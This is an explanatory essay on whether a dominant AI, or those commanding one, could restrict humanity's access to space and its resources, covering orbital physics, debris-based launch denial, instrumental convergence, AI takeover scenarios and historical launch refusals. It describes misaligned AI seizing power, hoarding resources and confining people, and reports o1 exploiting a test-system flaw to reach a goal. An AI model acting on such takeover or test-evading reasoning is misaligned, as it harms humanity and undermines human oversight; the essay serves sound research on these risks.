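# Could a dominant AI system restrict humanity's access to space and resources?

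## What would it mean for an AI to shut people out of space?

Access to space is the ability to send machines or people above the atmosphere and to use what is there. For decades after the first satellite launched in 1957, governments were almost alone in having this ability, but companies now have it too. As of mid-2025, more than 10,000 satellites were working in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground), according to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. People have barely used the sunlight, metals and land further out.

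Some researchers who study advanced AI ask whether most of humanity could lose access to space and its resources, or never gain the larger part of it. They are concerned with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system, or whoever commanded it, might gain enough control over rockets, satellites or weapons to decide who leaves Earth. No AI has ever closed off space to anyone, and the scenario is conjecture, although the relevant rocketry and energy figures are settled physics.

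### Launch, orbit and resources

People could lose access to space in at least three ways, and a dominant power might manage one without the others.

An AI might stop everyone else from sending rockets to orbit or beyond. Launch denial is the general term for this, whatever the method. It is the most complete form of exclusion because satellites wear out, and people who cannot replace them will eventually have none.

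An AI might instead make the useful orbits unusable while still letting spacecraft leave Earth. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that enough debris could make satellites ruinously expensive to operate yet barely hinder a craft that passes straight through. The loss would affect navigation, precise timing, communication links, weather forecasts and help in natural disasters, which D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, list among the services satellites provide. Forethought doubts that the economic damage would be catastrophic, and worries more about losing missile warning and the images that inspectors use to verify arms control agreements. A government that has lost them may be more tempted to strike first.

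An AI might also shut people out by taking the resources in space. People could keep their rockets and satellites, and even visit the Moon, while the AI held the asteroids, the best sites and the sunlight. It could do this without blockading Earth, as long as nobody was strong enough to contest its claim. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts the allocation of resources beyond Earth among the decisions that could become effectively permanent once advanced AI exists.

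Three kinds of actor could shut people out of space. The first is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Forethought describes a future in which such a system takes power from humanity but conserves the species, "as we have done with giant pandas". The second is a small group, perhaps the leaders of a company or a would-be dictator and their allies, in command of an AI that does exactly what they tell it to. The third is a state whose lead in AI has given it a lead in everything else, including rockets.

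A misaligned AI might exclude every human from space, while a state would presumably let its own citizens through and shut out most of humanity. Outsiders' options would also differ, because governments have long experience of bargaining with and deterring other states but none of doing so with a superintelligence. An AI's motives would differ from a state's too, and it might have no reason to confine anyone.

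### Why orbit is hard to reach and quick to cross

Most of the energy needed to reach low orbit goes into speed rather than height. Lifting a kilogram to 400 km takes nearly 4 megajoules, and giving it the speed to stay there takes about 30 more. A rocket that flew straight up to 400 km and shut off its engines would fall back. A satellite stays up because it is moving sideways fast enough, at about 7.8 km/s in the lowest orbits. At that speed it falls a little under five metres in one second, but it also travels so far that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it by the same amount, so it keeps falling and never lands.

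A rocket has to supply more than 7.8 km/s, because on the way up it also spends thrust on holding up its own weight, pushing through the air and steering. The total comes to about 9.4 km/s. Engineers call this figure delta-v, the change in speed that the engines must be able to produce, and the rocket equation converts it into fuel:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine, m₀ is the rocket's mass at liftoff and m₁ is its mass when the propellant (fuel and oxidiser) has run out. Rearranged, the equation gives m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ), so the liftoff mass grows exponentially with the speed required, because the rocket must also lift the propellant it will burn later. With a good kerosene engine, whose exhaust moves at about 3.3 km/s, the ratio is about 17, and 94% of the rocket's liftoff mass is propellant. Fourmilab's *Rocket Science* does the same calculation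 for a small rocket with a weaker engine, about 2.4 km/s by its figures, and gets a ratio of 52, or 98% propellant. With exhaust about a quarter slower, the rocket must be about three times as heavy at liftoff to reach the same speed with the same final mass.

The part of a rocket's launch mass that isn't propellant has to include tanks, engines and structure as well as cargo, which is why launchers drop their empty stages on the way. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, about 4% of launch mass can reach orbit, so putting one tonne in orbit takes about 25 tonnes on the pad.

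Travelling beyond low orbit is easier than reaching it. Escaping Earth's gravity takes √2 times the speed of a low orbit, so a craft already in orbit needs only about another 3.2 km/s. Semiconductor Engineering quotes the astronaut Don Pettit as saying that humanity's giant leap was reaching Earth orbit, not the first step on the Moon. This matters to anyone who wants to keep others on Earth, because the hardest part of every journey into space falls within the first few hundred kilometres.

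The Space Review's *Strategic geographical points in outer space* describes the space around Earth as a funnel, or gravity well, with Earth at the bottom. Low orbit, from about 200 km to 2,000 km up, lies deep in the well. Satellites there circle the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours and have a close view of the ground, but in the lower part thin air slows them and they must burn fuel to stay up. Geostationary orbit is much higher, at 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there takes as long to circle the Earth as the Earth takes to turn, so it stays above one spot and an antenna pointed at it never has to move. Only one ring around the planet has this property, and operators compete for places in it.

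Strategists look at such a map for chokepoints, which are places, firms or components that nearly all traffic depends on, so whoever controls them can stop everyone else. The Space Review identifies the small number of spaceports as the clearest chokepoints. It also reports strategist John Klein's argument that low orbit has become so crowded that it is a chokepoint itself. Forethought disagrees about the orbits, arguing that space has no equivalent of Gibraltar because rockets can go up in many directions and debris spreads out instead of massing in one spot.

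Forethought seems to have the stronger argument about departing craft, mainly because they spend so little time among the debris. Most satellites and debris in low orbit lie in a band about 1,000 km thick. A rocket climbing at 2 km/s crosses it in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays for years. Even if the rocket presents a hundred times the area to passing debris, as Forethought assumes, one crossing exposes it to only about a six-hundredth of what the satellite faces in a year. The model is crude because it spreads the debris evenly through the band, but that simplification is unlikely to explain so large a gap. It is harder to say how far deliberately created debris could close it.

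### How much lies beyond Earth

Energy is the simplest measure of what people would lose if they were cut off from the resources of space. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

People confined to Earth would not necessarily be poor, since 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would supply 85 times the energy humanity uses now. But they would have only a small fraction of the energy available nearby. If the roughly eight billion people alive today divided the Sun's output equally, each person's share would be more than 2,000 times what all of humanity currently uses. That is a known upper limit, but nobody knows how to build the collectors needed to reach it, and how quickly a space industry might grow is a separate question.

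Taking time into account makes the disproportion larger. 80,000 Hours points out that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars will be able to support life for tens of thousands of times longer. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts the hundreds of millions of years that remain to humanity on Earth with the trillions of years and billions of worlds beyond it. Forethought estimates that a civilisation could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. That figure includes other galaxies and assumes spacecraft that nobody has yet designed.

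### Would confinement be a catastrophe if everyone lived well?

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that permanently ruins humanity's future, whether or not it kills anyone. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in 2002, included anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Permanent confinement to Earth is a strong candidate under either definition, even if the planet is peaceful and prosperous. Michael Aird's survey of these definitions for Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as accepting that merely locking in the present state would count if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer right away but will never be able to do many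 things as an adult.

Much of the force of this argument comes from totalism, the view in population ethics that the goodness of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose Earth supports ten billion happy people for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁹ years of good life. If only one in a million of those 10²² star systems could support as many people for as long, Earth's share of the possible total would be about one part in 10¹⁶. Totalism therefore implies that confining humanity to Earth would lose almost all of the future's possible value and be nearly as bad as extinction.

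Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that physical location has no intrinsic moral importance. Any loss from shutting people out of space must therefore lie in how many good lives there are, and those lives need not be human. Greaves allows that a takeover by an AI that feels nothing might not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings whose lives went well. A consistent totalist would then have to accept that an AI that excluded people and filled the galaxy with flourishing minds might have done nothing terrible. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt totalism.

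Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to what the definitions imply. Extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life on Earth without major technological progress both count as existential catastrophes, and they think many people would find it bizarre to treat the two as morally equivalent. Outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but for a strict totalist the difference between these two really is about one part in 10¹⁶. Cremer and Kemp also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family that includes total utilitarianism, though they acknowledge that a view's unpopularity does not show it is wrong.

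Others deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of people. Forethought asks readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free from war and environmental destruction. Few people would risk that world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. If they are right to refuse, the utopia already has a good part of the value any future could have, and the empty galaxies matter much less. Forethought does not endorse this view. If value has a ceiling, then how much good an action does today depends on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems absurd. The people in the utopia also live "on Earth or beyond if they choose", and confinement would take that choice away.

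Person-affecting theories say roughly that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so on these theories the trillions of people who never exist lose nothing. Greaves notes that it is unclear what such theories imply even about extinction. Theories that give strong priority to preventing suffering might support staying on Earth, since 80,000 Hours concedes that life beyond it could be so full of conflict that it was bad overall.

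Even for those who accept the argument from potential, shutting people out of space would be an existential catastrophe only if the exclusion were lasting and nearly total. A blockade that was sure to end after a century would take away little of a potential measured over billions of years. Greaves observes that people living just after a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, so if an existential catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, they could not be certain that they had lived through one. Convergence Analysis would reserve the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. Losing the useful orbits would not come close. Keeping the whole solar system but losing everything past it is a stranger case, because humanity would be far richer than it is today but would hold only one star in 10²².

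Much of this dispute is about humanity staying on Earth by choice. If an AI or its owners kept people out of space, humanity would also be disempowered, meaning it would lose the ability to decide its own future in a lasting way. People can object to that even if they place no value on settling space. Cremer and Kemp call it highly risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the species. They were writing about scholars and their wealthy funders, but the warning applies more strongly to anyone who could control access to space.

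## Why would an AI keep people on Earth, and would it need to?

An AI could confine people to Earth without disliking them. Most writers on the subject argue that confinement, or something with the same effect, could be useful to an AI whatever its ultimate goal. Nobody has yet observed an AI in a position to act on such reasons, so the case rests on general claims about how agents with goals behave. Careful thinkers disagree about those claims.

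### Resources are useful for almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. For example, they would protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends a similar idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals because these help with nearly everything. Omohundro calls the tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file a tax return. People file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of whatever else they want.

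Suppose an AI's goal is to prove theorems. It could prove more of them with more computers, and computers need energy and matter, nearly all of which is beyond Earth. The AI would therefore have a reason to go into space, but it would have a reason to keep people out only if they would take resources it could use or interfere with its plans. A few thousand settlers on Mars would use very little. A growing human civilisation with its own AI systems might eventually claim half of the available resources, and stopping it before it left Earth would be far easier than stopping it after it had spread.

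An AI with a modest goal could still use more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

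Nor would impatience necessarily stop it. Suppose a probe costs c to send and brings in resources worth b after τ years, and the AI discounts the future at a rate r. Seen from today, sending the probe at time t is worth

e^(−rt) × (b × e^(−rτ) − c)

The first factor shrinks as t grows but never changes sign, so if a probe is worth sending now, an identical one will be worth sending in 100 million years. This is why Bostrom thinks discounting alone would not end expansion. Impatience does affect which resources the AI pursues. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a journey of 100 years has to return about 150 times the resources put into it. An impatient AI might therefore ignore the stars and focus much more on the asteroids or Earth.

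Some philosophers doubt the thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. Such an agent tends to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance, but Gallow would not give better than even odds that it chooses to acquire resources. Critics reply that none of Gallow's models contains an action much like acquiring resources, which is useful only for the choices it makes possible later. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, offers mathematical models that support Omohundro.

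Random desires may be a poor guide anyway, because companies train AI systems to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, expects companies to select for systems that try hard, since easygoing ones would earn less. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used a flaw in the test system to start a new copy and got the answer that way. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that it produces an unlimited appetite for resources, because o1's task had a definite end.

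### A rival out of reach

People who had built one superintelligence could build another. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks this alone would give an indifferent AI enough reason to destroy humanity, since the next superintelligence might threaten it even if people could not. He expects killing everyone to be easier than building a surveillance system that clever people could never evade. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

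If an AI did prefer watching people to killing them, it would have a reason to keep them close, because it would learn what distant people were doing only after a delay. A signal takes about four hours to reach Earth from Neptune and more than four years from the nearest star beyond the Sun. Confinement would also limit how strong a rival AI could become. One that people built secretly on Earth could draw on little more than the planet's fuels and sunlight, whereas one built near another star might in principle use billions of times as much power.

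Instead of keeping people on Earth, the AI could, for example, send guards with the travellers or reach the other stars first. It might also be too strong to worry. In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The fear of rivals is therefore most likely to matter while an AI is strong enough to stop rockets but not strong enough to ignore what they carry. That period might be short, but the AI would not have to lift the restrictions when it ended.

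A dictator or small group commanding an obedient AI would have similar worries about rivals, and would know who most of them were. Bostrom notes that a world government unsure of its stability might avoid developing technologies that made rebellion easier. Space settlement, which he doesn't mention there, seems a good example, because colonies could be years away from the nearest soldiers. A government that feared rebellion might keep even its supporters on Earth.

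### Would an AI leave people the Earth at all?

An AI can only confine people it has left alive, and some writers expect it to leave nobody. Yudkowsky, for example, disputes the claim that superintelligences will ignore Earth because the solar system is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over without a reason.

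Trade would not necessarily give an AI a reason to keep people on Earth. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the stronger country needs 26 hours of labour to supply itself with hot dogs and buns but only 25 if it trades, and the weaker country's hours fall from 50 to 45. The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't compare trading with the weaker country to taking its land, which is why the law did not protect horses once people had cars.

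As Yudkowsky says, his point is narrow. It shows that the size of the solar system won't protect anyone from an AI that is wholly indifferent to them. If the AI did care, the size would hardly matter, because keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The dispute is about whether an AI that had seized power would care about people even slightly.

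Christiano thinks an AI would quite plausibly spare people, even if it cared about them very little. He estimates that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth of its total. For humanity today, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and most societies spend far more than that on things like protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). An AI that built industry as fast as it could might boil the oceans, so Greenblatt expects the main drawback of sparing people to be a delay, probably of less than a month.

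Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so a delay does lose some of them. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, uses a figure of about four billion reachable galaxies, of which one becomes unreachable every few years. A year's delay would then lose less than one part in four billion, which fits Greenblatt's estimate.

Yudkowsky accepts that we would be saved if an AI cared about us even a tiny amount. But in a follow-up Q&A with the podcast Bankless, he argued that getting an AI to care slightly is as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11. Soares adds that an AI with a faint concern for something like humans might replace people with an improved imitation. The software comparison seems too strong, since people often care a little about animals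 without anyone having designed them to. Soares's worry is harder to dismiss, because "caring about people" could mean many things to a mind unlike ours.

Reasoning from fractions can also mislead. If about 10²² star systems are within reach, a billionth of them is still ten trillion. An AI that valued each extra system as much as the last would lose ten trillion systems' worth of whatever it wanted by giving up that fraction. An AI would give up that much to spare Earth only if it cared enough about people, or if extra systems had become worth little to it. Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments depend on something like one of these conditions being true.

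Greenblatt puts the chance that a victorious AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that this motive would not be enough to save them at about 20%. It might not be enough if the AI were very impatient, or if several AIs were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. After including other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. Greenblatt says these numbers are guesses. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

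If Greenblatt is roughly right, about three in four AI takeovers would leave survivors. Nesov thinks the survivors would live well but never get more than a tiny share of the resources beyond Earth, and calls this permanent disempowerment. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to treat them badly. Nesov compares its likely attitude to that of humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and found that they could preserve it safely and with few resources. Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of human extinction and a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, which leaves most of the probability on people living comfortably with a very small share of it.

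An AI that keeps people alive without sharing power could probably value them considerably more or less and still do the same. If their survival takes a billionth of its resources and an equal share takes half, the second concession is 500 million times as large as the first, which leaves plenty of room for an AI that would make one and refuse the other. A commenter on Nesov's post instead called this a fragile equilibrium, in which the AI would let people die out if it valued them slightly less and share power if it valued them slightly more.

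Even so, an AI that kept people alive would not have to keep them on Earth. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay observed that it could limit humanity's share of resources without confining anyone to the solar system, and would lose little by doing so. Nesov suggests that the human share might not be a separate place. Earth is an obvious boundary because people already live there, but an AI acting only out of generosity would have no reason to forbid travel beyond it. An AI would only forbid it if it feared a rival or wanted all the resources beyond Earth.

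### Four ways it could happen

These motives fit several sequences of events. The order matters because it determines who can still resist when people can no longer leave Earth.

In a conquest, the AI first takes control of computers, factories and weapons on Earth, defeats or outmanoeuvres governments, and makes sure that nobody can take power back. Greenblatt guesses that this stage would kill about a quarter of the population on average, provided the industrial expansion that followed did not kill everyone. The AI then builds up its industry, leaves the survivors somewhere to live, and bans them from having rockets or computers that could produce a rival.

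In a breakaway, an AI or its backers settle space while the rest of the world is still independent and well armed. They send out machines that can sustain themselves and build more machines from local materials. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's research note on launch denial, borrows Ord's word "totipotent" for a system that needs nothing from Earth and could eventually achieve anything that humanity on Earth could. A base on the Moon might pass for an ordinary industrial project for some time. Once it could survive without supplies, its owners would use debris or weapons to block others from following, which would give them time to grow too strong for anyone to challenge.

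An irrevocable pause on settling space would begin with governments' consent. They might agree that nobody should settle other worlds until they had decided who would own what. None of them would fully trust the others, so they might ask an AI to inspect launches and stop the forbidden ones, and design it to resist pressure from any single government. A century later, people might want to leave Earth, but the AI could still be enforcing the agreement exactly as its makers asked, perhaps because ending it requires unanimous consent and one signatory no longer exists.

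People could also lose access gradually, without anyone deciding to exclude them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control through economic obsolescence and political marginalisation even if every AI did as it was told. In a scenario from *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, people retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and they hand real power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The AIs are content to work for them at first, but the AIs' values drift, and at some point they stop following instructions. The process might take years or decades.

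People could lose access to space without the owners of space companies meaning to exclude them. This might begin with those companies letting AI systems design rockets, run mission control and choose investments. Firms run by AI would reinvest faster than people could and would come to own most of the launchers and the equipment in orbit. Everyone might still have a legal right to buy a launch, but few would be able to afford one.

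### The case for waiting on purpose

People have good reasons to consider postponing interstellar settlement. Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that once humanity is reasonably safe from existential risks, it should spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it can't undo, a period Ord calls the long reflection. Settlement could be hard to undo because a self-copying probe moving at a large fraction of the speed of light would be very hard to catch, and the values of whoever sent the first ones might spread across a galaxy before anyone else had a say. People have changed their minds about slavery and the treatment of women within a few centuries, so it would be odd to assume that the current generation has got everything right.

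Waiting seems to lose little. At Nesov's rate of loss, a thousand-year pause would forfeit a few hundred galaxies out of four billion, or less than a millionth. Nesov argues for pausing the development of advanced AI, and considers the objection that delay would leave humanity exposed to other disasters. Nesov replies that nearly all the existential risks on that timescale are of our own making, and that a world coordinated enough to enforce a long pause could probably deal with those as well. The same reply works fairly well against people who want settlements soon as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, but it is a weaker answer to people alive today who would like to go.

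A pause on space settlement would be hard to enforce. One self-copying craft might be enough to defeat it, so the pause would have to stop every launch of that kind for centuries. Moorhouse imagines a world that can't verify what rockets are carrying and agrees, through some accountable process, to fill orbit with debris so that nothing gets out, but thinks this very implausible. An AI inspector seems a more likely choice. It would have to be hard to overrule, because a government that could switch it off could then be the first to leave Earth.

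That requirement could make a pause permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) examines how advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable. Designers could test an AI in huge numbers of simulated situations, including high-stakes ones meant to tempt it into misbehaving, and might be able to read its thoughts directly. An AI that passed would reliably enforce the agreement, including any mistakes in it. Bostrom similarly notes that a world government might keep a binding commitment not to develop a technology even after developing it had become convenient. Ord's proposal needs a pause that humanity can end when it has finished thinking, and nobody has yet explained how to design one that humanity as a whole could easily end but no part of it could break.

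### Would whoever closed space already rule the Earth?

A sceptic can accept all of these motives and still doubt that exclusion from space deserves separate attention. Other states would fight any actor that tried to keep them out of space, and an actor strong enough to win that fight would already dominate the Earth, so exclusion would add nothing to its power. On this view, people who fear exclusion should concentrate on preventing the takeover.

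Moorhouse makes this argument about an actor that sends totipotent craft into space and then uses its remaining forces on Earth to fill orbit with debris. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, so the rest of the world would have a good chance of stopping the attempt. Other countries could also rush to launch their own craft before debris blocked the way. These would not need to be totipotent, since they would only have to stop or delay the leader. A coalition would probably form to disarm the culprit. If the coalition won, the rest of the world might have lost a little time. If it lost, the culprit would control the Earth, and Moorhouse sees no reason why it would not have sought that control directly, without the craft and the debris.

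The objection holds if the AI takes power by conquest. An AI that has already defeated every government gains little further power by grounding their rockets, and a safeguard that dealt only with rockets would come too late. Excluding people from space could still make the harm much worse if, as totalism implies, most of the value at stake lies beyond Earth.

The objection doesn't apply to gradual loss, which involves no fight. AI systems do run the Earth by the end of that process, but people could lose their place in space well before then. Machines already do almost all the work beyond the atmosphere, and they don't need air or food. Human owners and voters might therefore still govern their own countries long after they had lost influence over what happens in orbit.

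The objection also fails for an irrevocable pause, because the enforcer would get its power from the governments it restrained. The ability to inspect cargo and disable a rocket would not enable an AI to collect taxes or police a city. The AI might use its control over launches to demand more, and governments that relied on satellites would find it hard to refuse. But it could keep people out of space permanently without making such a demand.

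The objection matters most in a breakaway, where it depends on the order of events. If the actor's main strength is still on Earth when it starts to block access to space, Moorhouse's reasoning holds and others can attack it there. If it has already established a self-sustaining base beyond Earth, Moorhouse accepts that the rest of the world could find it much harder to intervene. The actor might then control access to space without controlling any country, and defeating its allies on Earth would not restore access. Moorhouse doubts that a lunar base could block access with debris, but debris is only one possible method. The base would also have to be fully independent, because if it still needed computer chips from Earth, for example, other countries could stop sending them and wait for it to fail.

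## Has any power ever controlled others' access to space?

No government or company has ever stopped everyone else from reaching orbit. Several have refused to sell a launch, an engine or a part to buyers who depended on them, and these refusals are the best historical evidence about launch denial. The buyers usually found an alternative, although India needed twenty years to master the engine technology it had tried to buy.

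### Symphonie, a satellite that could fly but not compete

In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites for geostationary orbit. Europe had no rocket that could put them there. The United States did, but it also had a commercial interest in Intelsat, the international consortium that aimed to run a single global satellite network. An American company, Comsat, held 61% of the consortium. Since 1965 American policy had been to avoid helping other countries set up rival systems.

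In 1968, the French and German partners in the Symphonie satellite project asked NASA for a launch. NASA answered that it would provide a rocket if the two sides could agree on the "experimental character" of the project. Venditti (2019), in *Europeanization of Space*, explains that this condition ruled out regular commercial or government traffic. The partners took the answer as a refusal to launch any satellite that might earn money.

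The Americans later set out terms for all regional satellite systems. In a January 1971 *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, U. Alexis Johnson told Comsat's president that the backers of such a system would have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's members that it would do the consortium no significant economic harm. The United States would not promise in advance to launch a system that failed this test. Since Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of winning that vote against American opposition, the rule came close to an American veto. Comsat had the most to lose from a European rival, and a covering note shows that its president had supplied wording for the letter the day before.

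Europe's own rocket, Europa II, exploded soon after launch in November 1971. The partners also asked the Soviet Union, but it could not have launched Symphonie before 1976, so they accepted the American terms. The two satellites launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses.

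By then Europe had decided to build another rocket. Ministers from ten countries approved Ariane on 31 July 1973, and it first flew on 24 December 1979. Within about fifteen years it had most of the world's commercial launch market.

The American conditions were only part of the reason Europe built Ariane, although ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* presents them as the impetus. European governments had been working on a launcher since the early 1960s, well before anyone asked NASA to carry Symphonie, and France had wanted one from the start. Symphonie's delays also had other causes. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) noted that the first launch had already slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973 and that the budget had grown from $40 million to almost $130 million. It attributed part of the delay to the rule that French and German firms receive equal shares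 of the work. Switching to an American rocket added only about half a year.

The American terms mattered more to the debate over what to do next. Britain had long argued that buying American launches would be cheaper than developing a European rocket. That was probably true, but only for customers the Americans were willing to sell to.

### India's twenty-year engine

India needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, to launch its own heavy communications satellites. The exhaust leaves such an engine at about 4.5 km/s, compared with 3.3 km/s for a good kerosene engine. Moving a satellite from low orbit onto a path towards geostationary orbit requires a speed change of about 2.4 km/s. By the rocket equation, e^(−2.4/4.5), or 59%, of the starting mass remains after the burn with hydrogen, compared with 48% with kerosene. The hydrogen engine therefore delivers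 about a fifth more mass, although some of that is the rocket stage itself.

In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. In May 1992 the State Department announced a two-year ban on American trade and government contracts with both agencies, and offered to consider a waiver if they ended the deal (*US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992).

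People still disagree about whether the deal threatened to spread missiles. Russian and Indian officials said the technology had only peaceful uses, and cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because their fuel boils away while the rocket stands fueled. But The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes S. Chandrashekhar, who worked at ISRO's headquarters at the time, as saying that the contract "clearly violated" the regime and that nobody at ISRO would listen to him. He also expected Moscow to give in, given the state of its economy.

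He was right, but sanctions alone were not enough. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reports that Russia held out until the United States offered it access to the commercial satellite market and a role in the planned space station. In July 1993 the head of the Russian Space Agency announced that Russia would sell India finished engines but transfer no more technology. Glavkosmos said that about 80% of the technology had already gone to India. An American diplomatic source replied that the Indians could not complete an engine without the rest.

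India's government expected to test its own cryogenic stage by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. The stage's first flight, in April 2010, failed. *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), a ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, dates the first success to 5 January 2014.

American pressure can explain only part of those twenty years. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) calls it a major reason for the delay but argues that India was not purely a victim, because the remaining difficulties were technological. For example, a fuel pump shut down during the 2010 flight, and engineers had to change the alloy of a fuel tank after finding cracks in 2013. India also had finished Russian engines to study and fly from the 1990s onward. If Glavkosmos was right about the 80%, the missing 20% must have included many of the difficult parts.

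India kept its access to geostationary orbit throughout this time by buying launches abroad, mainly from Arianespace, which sells flights on Europe's Ariane rocket. Europe had developed Ariane partly because of an earlier American refusal, and its availability reduced the effect of the later American refusal on India.

### How a small part can ground a satellite

The United States has also restricted the use of Chinese rockets without controlling the rockets. From 1988 it let American companies send satellites to China for launch. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded with an American satellite aboard, and the satellite's manufacturer, Loral, led a review of the accident for the insurers. Loral gave the Chinese a report before consulting the American officials who license such exports. Because China's space rockets shared their design with its long-range missiles, members of Congress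 feared that the report would make the missiles more reliable.

Congress responded in 1998 with a law that put satellites back under the rules for exporting weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), starting in March 1999. SpaceNews reports that the State Department generally refused to license exports to China, though the law did not forbid them outright. The rules also covered components, so a European company building a satellite for an Asian customer needed US government permission to launch it from China if it contained even a minor American part.

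China's commercial launches soon stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, updated in October 2003, reported none since 2000. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, in SpaceWar's *China Launches AsiaSat6* (2005), dated the last launch of a commercial telecommunications satellite to 1999. Commercial launches resumed on 12 April 2005 with a satellite from the French company Alcatel, which advertised it as "ITAR-free".

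The advertising was wrong about at least one product. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts that the State Department later found American parts in the range's best-selling satellite, because some suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 the manufacturer had abandoned the line. The United States relaxed its satellite rules for most countries in 2014 but kept the ban on China.

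American companies blamed the export controls for driving customers to foreign competitors. In a 2007 government survey, they estimated that licensing problems had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The American share of satellite manufacturing had also fallen, from 63% in the late 1990s to 41%. Hoffner doubts that the controls were the main cause, because the fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom and the American share had reached 69% by 2013, before the reform. If Hoffner is right, the controls hurt the United States less than its industry claimed, and governments may be wrong to assume that such controls always harm the country that imposes them.

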